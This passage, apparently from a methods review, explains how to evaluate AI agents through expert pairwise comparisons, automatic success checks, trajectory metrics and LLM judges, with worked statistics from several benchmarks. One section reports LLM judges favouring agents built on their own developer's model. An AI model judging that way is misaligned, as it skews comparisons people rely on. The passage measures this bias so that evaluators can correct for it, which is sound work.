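A Bradley-Terry model becomes useful with three or more systems, especially when some have faced harder opponents. Suppose A beats B in 30 of 40 decided pairs and B beats C in 24 of 40, but nobody has compared A with C. B wins 42.5% of its comparisons and C wins 40%, so they look almost level, but B's share is low because half of its comparisons were against A. The model places A 1.10 log-odds above B and B 0.41 above C, and predicts that A would beat C 82% of the time.

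That prediction assumes that a single strength describes each system. Real agents can form a cycle, in which A usually beats B, B beats C and C beats A, because each is good at different things. The model can't represent this, so organisers should check its predictions against direct results where they have them. If every system meets every other equally often and there are no ties, the model ranks them by total wins.

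Rankings also need many judgements. In *Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (2026), a study of computer-generated speech in Indian languages, a Bradley–Terry ranking of five systems needed about 200 raters to become stable. A few experts can't be expected to put six similar agents in a reliable order.

#### More systems, more pairs, the same tasks

With six agents and ten tasks, as in *RIFT*, one poor run appears in five of the 150 pairs. *When Pair Count Is Not the Sample Size* (Huang, 2026) examined how much such reuse can matter, using the 8,911 pairs formed by 134 entries on a coding leaderboard. It estimated how often two entries' scores were within five percentage points of each other. Intervals for this proportion that allowed for shared entries were 2.4 to 2.9 times as wide as one that treated the pairs as independent.

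Those wider intervals are for claims about future entries. In a review of six named agents, the claim is usually narrower and concerns how those six would do on other tasks of the same kind. The uncertainty in that claim comes from the choice of tasks, so the organisers should resample whole tasks, keeping all 15 pairs from each task together.

### Two small audits of research agents

*MMDeepResearch-Bench* (Huang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) illustrates these problems. The benchmark has 140 tasks for agents that write cited reports from text and images, and it scores the reports automatically. The paper compares these scores with human judgement in two small blind audits, in which raters saw the reports and images but not the agents' trajectories.

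In the first audit, a pilot, two people from outside the team compared 20 pairs of reports and answered A, B or tie. They agreed on 13 pairs, with a kappa of 0.466, and an author settled the other seven without knowing which system had written which report. The paper reports "strict agreement" of 40.0% at the scoring system's default weights and 38.3% to 45.0% at six other settings. This appears to be agreement between the automatic scores and the human labels, since changing the weights could not affect how often the two raters agreed.

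The percentages appear to be based on 60 labels, three per pair, because 38.3% is 23 out of 60 and 45.0% is 27. The worst and best settings would then differ by four labels, and Huang and colleagues rightly call the differences statistically inconclusive. The 95% interval for the 40.0% would run from 29% to 53% if all 60 labels were independent, and from 22% to 61% if only the 20 pairs were. Both ranges include the roughly 33% that someone would get right by guessing at random among three answers.

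The second audit covered 48 judgements about images, and its two raters agreed closely, with a weighted kappa of 0.887. The raters accepted all 13 items that the automatic check had marked as supported, but with only 13 items, the Wilson interval for the acceptance rate extends down to 77%. The audit didn't measure how often the check rejects an image that does support its claim.

An earlier and larger study had produced better figures. Twelve annotators from Huang and colleagues' group compared reports on all 140 tasks, with three votes per pair. The automatic scores matched the majority preference 73.5% of the time, and agreement among the annotators was 69.8%. Only these totals survive, and the researchers state that they can't reconstruct the individual votes, the number of pairs, how ties were treated or how the 69.8% was calculated. Nobody can work out a confidence interval for either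 figure or check whether a few tasks produced most of the agreement. The 20-pair pilot is much weaker evidence about the scoring system, but readers can assess its uncertainty.

### What small reviews are good for

A small review can detect large differences between agents. Twenty decided pairs have an 80% chance of detecting a true win rate of 80%. Lee studied pairs of models with at least 200 decided votes on Chatbot Arena, a public voting site. In the median pair, the better model won 82% of the time, and 26 votes would have been enough to detect that with 90% power. These pairs aren't a random sample, since clear contests tend to attract more votes, and two versions of one agent may differ by only a few points. Still, a team choosing between two very different agents may need only a few weeks of expert time.

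Small reviews can also uncover failures that no one thought to test for. If an agent makes a particular mistake in 10% of its runs, there is a 98.5% chance that 40 runs will include at least one example. The chance is 87% if the mistake occurs in 5% of runs, and 33% if it occurs in 1%. No significance test is needed to show that an agent can enter an invoice twice if reviewers find one duplicate.

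Not seeing a failure proves much less. If none of the 40 runs contains a duplicate, the true rate could still be as high as 7%. For a company that enters thousands of invoices a month, that would mean hundreds of errors. A small review is a good reason to build an automatic check for a fault the experts found, but it doesn't justify skipping checks for other faults.

### What the report must disclose

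Card and colleagues examined 117 comparisons from human evaluations at a 2019 conference on language processing. In 34% of the experiments, the paper didn't state how many ratings each item received, and in 28% it didn't state how many people did the rating. Without those numbers, readers can't tell 120 independent votes from 40 pairs that three people judged. A report on an expert side-by-side review should give at least the following:

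| Subject | What to disclose |
|---|---|
| Tasks | How many there were, who chose them and how, and which share a source |
| Runs | Attempts per task, the rule for choosing among them, limits on time and tools, and the number of failed or excluded runs |
| Raters | How many there were, what made them experts, any link to the systems' developers, and how many pairs each one judged |
| Questions | The exact wording and anchors for each scale, and what the raters could see |
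| Votes | Wins, losses and ties on each scale, overall and for each rater |
| Agreement | The full table of votes from before any discussion, with raw agreement and a chance-corrected measure |
| Analysis | The treatment of ties, the type of interval, the unit of resampling and any correction for several tests |
| Plans | The main question, the intended number of pairs and the stopping rule, with a note of anything the organisers changed after seeing votes |

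The organisers should also state the smallest difference their review had a good chance of detecting. With 40 decided pairs and 80% power, the smallest detectable true win rate is about 72%, so a reader who cares about a 60% win rate will know that the review was too small to detect it reliably.

Finally, researchers should publish each vote with anonymous codes for the task, run and rater. Pandita and colleagues note that evaluation datasets usually lack rater codes that stay the same across items. Adding these codes takes almost no effort during the review but may be impossible afterwards, as the earlier study for *MMDeepResearch-Bench* shows.

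## What expert comparisons add to automatic scores

Experts can read a few dozen pairs of trajectories, while a program can score every run an agent makes, so it makes sense to save the experts for what a program can't find. The three main kinds of automatic scores are success checks, trajectory metrics and verdicts from LLM judges.

### Success checks

A success check tests only the result of a run. In the bookkeeper's task, a program could search the accounts for a $2,640 entry. If the person who wrote the check was thinking only of a missing entry, both runs would pass, including the one that entered the invoice twice.

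A stricter check compares everything the agent changed with the expected changes. *MM-ToolSandBox*, which tests agents on simulated phone apps, does this and gives partial credit. GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort had the closest match, scoring 0.865 out of 1, while Claude 4.5 Opus scored 0.848. But an LLM judge that accepted only runs with no fault on any of five criteria passed 48.8% of Claude's runs and 41.5% of GPT-5.4's. The ranking therefore depends on whether one wrong field counts as a small mistake or a failure.

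Success checks also can't show which of two runs is better when both pass or both fail. *PADMÉ* (Chang, Mao and Qi, 2026) built 1,000 pairs of customer-service runs by instructing an agent to do better on a stated criterion in one run than in the other. The benchmark's own check gave both runs the same score in 836 pairs. In 329 pairs, the criterion was whether the agent had resolved the customer's problem, and 271 of those still received equal scores. The instructions didn't always produce the intended difference, so some of the equal scores were probably right.

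### Code that passes its tests

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used set of real programming problems from open-source projects. An agent proposes a code change, called a pull request (PR), and a program runs the project's tests on it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined whether the maintainers of such projects would accept these changes in *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026). Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 changes written by agents, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

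The maintainers would have turned down roughly half of the changes that passed the tests. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* gives a range of half to two-thirds, depending on the model. The share of changes that maintainers would merge averaged 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed, according to daily.dev's summary of the study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main*.

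Maintainers sometimes reject good work, so the researchers mixed in human-written changes known to be good. If, hypothetically, maintainers accepted 70% of those and 35% of the agents' test-passing changes, the agents' adjusted acceptance rate would be 35 / 70, or 50%. METR's estimate of roughly half already includes such an adjustment.

The maintainers' reasons for rejecting changes included poor code quality, damage to unrelated code and failure to do what the change was for. Better tests could catch many of the last two problems. Code quality is harder to test because it depends on how easy the next person to edit the code will find it to work with.

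The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025, so the figure may be out of date. Unlike human contributors, they had no chance to revise their work after feedback, and METR doesn't present the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do. The maintainers judged finished changes one at a time, not side by side.

Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that the tests in a pull request can be too strict, because their authors wrote them to check one particular change rather than every valid solution. Experts who read only the runs that passed will miss these cases, so a sample for review should include some failures.

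### Matching a reference path

Trajectory metrics score the steps of a run. The simplest ones compare the agent's tool calls with a correct sequence prepared in advance. He, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *TRAJECT-Bench*, use three such measures:

- Exact match requires the agent to have called the same tools as the reference path, ignoring their inputs.
- Inclusion is the share of the reference tools that the agent called.
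- Tool usage compares the inputs with the reference inputs.

Suppose the reference path for the bookkeeper's task uses the currency tool and the calculator and writes once to the accounts. In a new run, Run C, the agent takes the rate for 3 March from the central bank's website and does everything else correctly.

| Run | Tools called | Exact match | Inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Currency tool twice, calculator, write, read | No | 3 of 3 |
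| B | Web search, calculator, write twice | No | 2 of 3 |
| C | Web search, calculator, write | No | 2 of 3 |

Run C did the task well, but it gets the same scores as Run B, which left a duplicate invoice. Run C loses credit only because the reference path's author expected a different source. Run A fails exact match partly because the agent read the accounts to check whether its entry had gone through.

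The results in *TRAJECT-Bench* suggest that agents often reach the right answer without matching the reference tool calls. On indirectly worded requests, GPT-5 mini gave the right answer 38.0% of the time but called exactly the reference tools only 15.5% of the time. In at least 22.5% of these tasks, therefore, the answer was right but the tools didn't match. The agent may have found another valid route, made a harmless extra call or already had the answer, and exact match can't distinguish between these. These mismatches occurred even though *TRAJECT-Bench* had removed tools with overlapping functions to make the correct paths less ambiguous.

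Adding more reference paths helps, but Kim and colleagues consider it prohibitively expensive to write down every valid one. Matching an agent's steps to a reference path works best when the order is fixed, such as when the agent must confirm a customer's identity before issuing a refund. Matching can also locate a weakness with little effort. For example, a study by He and colleagues found that exact-match scores fell most steeply as the number of required tools rose from three to five.

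### Scoring without a reference path

Kim and colleagues' method, TRACE, needs no reference path. It stores each tool call, its input and its result in an "evidence bank". After a run with a correct answer, a language model picks out the smallest set of entries that would support that answer. Efficiency is the share of entries in that set:

efficiency = (necessary entries) / (all entries)

TRACE also has the model check whether each of the agent's thoughts follows from the evidence so far and whether the agent tries something sensible after a tool fails.

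Run C would score 3 / 3, so TRACE removes the penalty for taking another route. Run A made five calls, three of which support the final answer, so it would score 60%. Run B made four, three of which support the answer, so it would score 75%. Run B would score higher than Run A even though it duplicated the invoice, because Run A made a call to check that it hadn't created a duplicate. A language model might count that check as necessary, but the definition doesn't require it to.

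To test TRACE, Kim and colleagues inserted flaws into good trajectories and measured how often TRACE labelled the steps correctly. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the evaluator, accuracy on unnecessary steps was 94.6%, compared with 86.1% when the same model read the trajectory without the evidence bank. Planted flaws are useful for testing because the correct labels are known, but they don't show whether TRACE agrees with an expert about a seemingly redundant call that was a sensible precaution.

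An agent can also score well on one metric by doing very little. Mistral-7B produced no correct answers but scored 0.999 out of 1 for avoiding unsupported thoughts, because it stopped when it could not proceed.

### RideWay: turning votes into a formula

Expert votes can help design a metric as well as test one. Han and colleagues did both with RideWay, a Chinese-language benchmark in which agents book car rides for a simulated user. They ran 24 models three times each on 58 tasks. A run counted as successful if at least two of three LLM judges passed it.

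The team first measured how much effort each task needs. Three people did every task with the same tools and the same simulated user as the agents. The task's reference effort was their median number of tool calls and their median number of messages to the user. Any calls or messages an agent made beyond those medians counted as excess, and an agent that made fewer had an excess of zero.

Raters then compared successful runs blind, without seeing these counts. They were told to judge only whether an agent took detours, and to ignore tone and politeness. The team used 320 votes on 44 tasks to set the penalties, and kept 80 votes on the other 14 tasks for testing.

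#### From votes to penalties

Han and colleagues gave each run a cost:

C = a × (excess tool calls) + b × (excess turns)

A turn here is one message from the agent to the user. The probability that raters prefer run i to run j depends on the difference in cost, as in the Bradley–Terry model:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(Cⱼ − Cᵢ))

A run with a lower penalty is more likely to win. The weights that best fitted the votes were a = 0.1235 for each tool call and b = 0.2448 for each message, so an extra message counts about twice as much as an extra tool call (90% interval for the ratio 1.40 to 2.96).

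The final score, called Efficiency Utility, is zero for a failed run. For a successful one it is e^−C, which works out as:

U = 0.8838^(excess tool calls) × 0.7829^(excess turns)

Suppose people needed seven tool calls and eight messages to book an airport trip, and an agent took 11 calls and 10 messages. Its excess is four calls and two turns:

U = 0.8838⁴ × 0.7829² = 0.61 × 0.61 = 0.37

A second successful run with three excess turns and no excess calls scores 0.48. The model predicts that raters would prefer it to the run that scored 0.37 56% of the time, which is close to even. The penalties reflect how consistently raters chose the shorter run, not how long anything took, so a score of 0.37 doesn't mean that the agent wasted 63% of the user's time.

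#### Testing the score on new votes

Of the 80 held-out votes, 75 expressed a preference:

| Pairs | Number | Score agreed with the rater |
|---|---|---|
| All | 75 | 78.7% |
| Excess turns differed | 53 | 90.6% |
| Excess turns differed by more than three | 41 | 100% |
| Excess turns differed by one to three | 12 | 58.3% |
| Only tool calls differed | 22 | 50.0% |

The score did best where the difference was large enough for almost anyone to notice. On the 22 pairs that differed only in tool calls, the rater preferred the run with fewer calls half the time.

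The fitted penalties added little. An unweighted sum of excess calls and excess turns agreed with 77.3% of the votes, only one pair fewer out of 75 than the fitted penalties. The votes were more useful for showing where counting calls and turns stops working.

A second rater judged 23 of the pairs that differed only in tool calls and agreed with the first rater on 78.3% of them. The automatic score agreed with the first rater on 52.2% of these pairs and with the second on 60.9%. These figures are rough because they come from only 23 pairs, but the raters seem to have responded to something in the transcripts that the counts leave out.

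Han and colleagues looked at the 11 pairs where the rater preferred the run with more calls but the other run scored higher. In all 11, the extra calls were mainly useful checks. In a sightseeing task, the run with 28 calls used 18 of them to check travel times between stops before choosing a route. In another pair, the user had asked for a male driver and a no-smoking car, then changed the time of the ride. The agent that made 10 calls applied these preferences to the new booking, while the agent that made five dropped them. The second agent's run scored higher and the LLM judges had passed it as a success, so an expert reading the pair would have caught a fault that both automatic methods missed.

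#### What the score can be used for

The score can distinguish between agents with the same success rate. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 both succeeded in 88.1% of their attempts at the 14 held-out tasks, but GPT-5.5's successful runs had an average score of 0.80, compared with 0.69 for Claude's.

Most of the votes came from one rater, so the penalties partly reflect that person's taste. The raters were employees and interns whose jobs include labelling data, with no stated background in ride booking. They judged only the efficiency of successful runs, which is much narrower than judging whether an agent used its tools soundly. An agent that books the right car after sending a risky request to the wrong tool could still score 1 if it stayed within the reference effort.

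### How closely do LLM judges match people?

An LLM judge can take account of what a tool call was for, so it should avoid some of the errors that come from counting. In *MM-ToolSandBox*, the three experts who marked 100 trajectories agreed well with one another, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.782. The judge, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, matched their majority verdict on 86 trajectories. The published rates imply this breakdown:

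| | Experts passed the run | Experts failed the run |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed it | 32 | 2 |
| Judge failed it | 12 | 54 |

The LLM judge rarely accepted bad work but rejected 12 of the 44 runs that the experts accepted, so *MM-ToolSandBox* treats its published success rates as lower bounds. Such strictness does little harm to a comparison if it applies equally to every agent. But if most of the wrong rejections fall on one agent because it uses unusual but valid methods, that agent will rank too low. Two other LLM judges ranked the agents in nearly the same order, which supports the ranking, although judges can share a bias.

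#### PADMÉ's constructed pairs

Chang and colleagues wanted to test judges without collecting human votes each time. They labeled each pair of runs in advance, with the run given better instructions as the expected winner. To check 150 of these labels, they used three software engineers and three computer science researchers from their own company, all of whom had built agents or used them to develop software. Two panels of three compared 75 pairs each, judging each pair on one criterion: friendliness, clarity or whether the agent resolved the problem.

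The panel's majority agreed with the constructed label in 73.3% of pairs. Two small language models then removed pairs in which they didn't detect the intended difference, and agreement rose to 84.6% on the remaining 104. Two members of the same panel chose the same run only 67.6% of the time on average, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.35.

The team tested 25 models as judges on all 1,000 filtered pairs. Each judge scored the two runs in each pair separately and was correct if it gave the higher score to the run with the better instructions. Accuracy ranged from 36.8% for Qwen3-4B to 85.1% for Claude Opus 5.

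Much of that range comes from ties, which counted as errors. Qwen3-4B gave both runs the same score in 56.9% of pairs. When its scores differed, it picked the intended run about 85% of the time, compared with 89% for Claude Opus 5. The pairs it scored differently were probably the easier ones. Even so, a small model may judge much better if organisers have it compare two runs directly instead of scoring each one separately.

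Claude Opus 5's 85.1% score measures its agreement with constructed labels, not with people. If those labels match the human majority on 84.6% of all pairs, Claude Opus 5 could agree with that majority on about 70% to 95% of them. Narrowing that range would require human votes on the same pairs.

Judges were also less accurate on some comparisons than others. Their average accuracy was 79.5% for friendliness, 67.9% for resolving the problem and 62.0% for clarity. Accuracy was 73.6% when one run had instructions to be bad and the other to be good, but 63.4% when the choice was between acceptable and good. Two strong agents will mostly produce pairs that are close in quality, so a judge's average on a mixed test may overstate its accuracy in comparing them.

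#### Long trajectories

Long runs give a judge more chances to miss an error. For *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) recorded people doing computer tasks that took a median of 121 steps. They also wrote a second, slightly different instruction for each task, and pairing a recording with the wrong instruction produced a run that looks competent but doesn't do what the user asked. In one example, the instruction was to draw a triangle in a logo, but the person drew a pentagon, then coloured and exported it without trouble.

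GPT-5.5 with tools for searching the record was the best judge on 528 items chosen because three other models often got them wrong. It accepted 71.8% of the valid runs and rejected 90.0% of the invalid ones, for an average of 80.9%. Qwen 3.6 27B, which received a fixed set of screenshots, had a similar average of 77.6% but accepted 93.8% of the valid runs and rejected only 61.5% of the invalid ones.

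For an agent that completed half of its tasks, these two judges would report very different success rates, about 41% from GPT-5.5 and about 66% from Qwen. Both did much better on easier items, averaging 92.6% and 96.0%. Lù and colleagues tested verdicts on single runs, but *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) found that judges choosing between two tool-using trajectories also became much less accurate when the trajectories were long.

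#### Order and model family

Podivilov and colleagues also tested their judge by swapping the sides. Its score s is positive when the second run is better, so if order has no influence, a swap should only change the sign. The team separated the difference between the agents from the effect of order like this:

difference between agents = (s(A,B) − s(B,A)) / 2

effect of order = (s(A,B) + s(B,A)) / 2

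The judge's average score for the end result was −0.39 when Claude Opus 4.7 was A and the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 was B, and 0.35 when the order was reversed. The difference between the agents is therefore −0.37, in favour of Opus, and the effect of order is −0.02. Order had similarly small effects on the other four qualities the judge compared.

These averages cover many pairs, so they might not show whether a judge favours the first run in some pairs and the second in others. The test in which GLM-5.1 produced both sets of runs also looks less reassuring for the end result than for tool calls. The effect of order on the end-result score was only −0.01, but the two sets appeared to differ by 0.20, more than half the gap between Opus and Haiku. One set may have gone better by chance, in which case a consistent judge would score it higher.

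Judges may also favour models from their own developer. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same 157 comparisons between agents built on those two models. The judges picked different winners in 23% of the comparisons. In 18% of all comparisons, each judge chose the agent built on its own model, and in 5% each chose the other agent. This preference for their own model was strongest when they judged how pleasant the agent was to work with. Both judges still preferred the GPT-5.5 agent on average.

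### Should judges replace experts?

There is a strong case for replacing experts with automatic judges, which cost less and can cover more comparisons. No team can spend an hour of expert time per pair on every change to its software, but Podivilov and colleagues' judges compare a new version of their agent with an old one every night. The judges also give written reasons, which can correct a misleading score. Kimi K2.6 came last on their leaderboard, but the written reviews showed that most of its failed tool calls came from badly formed requests, which the team attributed to a fault at the company serving the model.

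Human verdicts are also an imperfect standard. Podivilov and colleagues found long coding trajectories exhausting to grade by hand. In their informal trials, automated judges agreed with people at least as well as people agreed with one another, though the researchers don't treat this as conclusive and haven't yet run a formal study. Agreement within PADMÉ's panels was low. If two experts agree on only two-thirds of pairs, it is unreasonable to reject an automated judge for matching one of them at the same rate.

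The main argument against replacing experts with a judge model is that the model's errors can consistently favour one agent. Suppose experts would prefer Agent A in 60 of 100 pairs, and the judge agrees with them on 85 of the 100. If its 15 errors all favour A, A will get 75 wins. If they all favour B, A will get only 45 and lose the comparison. Judging more pairs doesn't help, because the same bias affects each new one. Experts have biases too, but a team can recruit people with different backgrounds to avoid relying on a single set of biases.

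A team has to collect human votes to discover a pattern of errors like the one in the disagreements between users and LLM judges on DSArena. LLM judges can do most of the comparisons, but experts still have to do enough of them to measure the judges' errors on the agents being compared.

### A combined procedure

No study described here tests a complete procedure for combining the three kinds of evidence, but their results support one along these lines:

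1. Run the success check and any simple rules, such as a search for duplicate entries, on every run.
2. Have an LLM judge compare every pair twice, with the sides swapped.
3. Give experts a random sample of the pairs, without showing them any automatic score.
4. Give them a second set of pairs on which the automatic scores disagree, and analyse it separately.
5. Check the judge against experts again whenever the judge, its instructions or the agents change.

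The random sample allows the organisers to correct the judge's overall result:

corrected win rate = (judge's rate on all pairs) + (experts' rate on the sample − judge's rate on the sample)

Suppose the judge picks Agent A in 62% of 1,000 pairs, each from a different task. In a random sample of 60 of those pairs, the judge picks A in 38 and the experts pick A in 32. The experts' rate is 10 points lower, and subtracting that from 62% gives a corrected win rate of 52%, which leaves A only slightly ahead.

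This estimate is more precise when the judge and the experts disagree less often. If they disagree on 12 of the 60 pairs, the margin of error is about 11 points, hardly better than the 13 points from the expert votes alone. If they disagree on only three, the margin falls to about six points. Matching that with expert votes alone would take well over 200 pairs.

#### Why disagreements need their own analysis

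The second set might include pairs where the judge rates a run that failed the success check higher, where its verdict changes when the sides are swapped, or where judges from two different developers give different verdicts. These pairs are the best places to look for a test that is too strict or a judge that misses a type of error. If the experts find that a check misses duplicate invoices, a programmer can add a rule to catch them so that experts no longer need to look for them.

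Disputed pairs are unusual by design. Suppose the judge is right on 90% of all pairs and on 50% of the disputed ones. If the organisers pool 60 random pairs with 40 disputed ones, the judge will appear to be right only 74% of the time. Pooling could also distort the win rate.

Rating the disputed pairs also can't reveal errors that all the automatic methods share, such as the dropped no-smoking preference in RideWay. Experts have a chance of finding those only in the random sample, so they should rate that sample if they have time for just one of the two sets.

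#### When the models change

An LLM judge that is accurate for one group of agents may be less accurate for another. In RideWay, a person marked 75 runs as successes or failures without seeing the LLM judges' verdicts. The person's marks matched the verdicts on all 30 runs from the stronger half of the models, but on only 38 of the 45 from the weaker half. In PADMÉ, the judges' average accuracy was 74.9% on runs by one agent model and 65.1% on runs by another.

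If only the judge changes, the organisers can run the new judge on pairs that experts have already compared and see whether agreement drops. If the agents change, they need fresh pairs, because the old ones won't contain the new agents' mistakes. With 100 pairs and 85% agreement, the 95% interval runs from 77% to 91%, so a check this size can reveal a serious decline but will often miss a drop of a few points.
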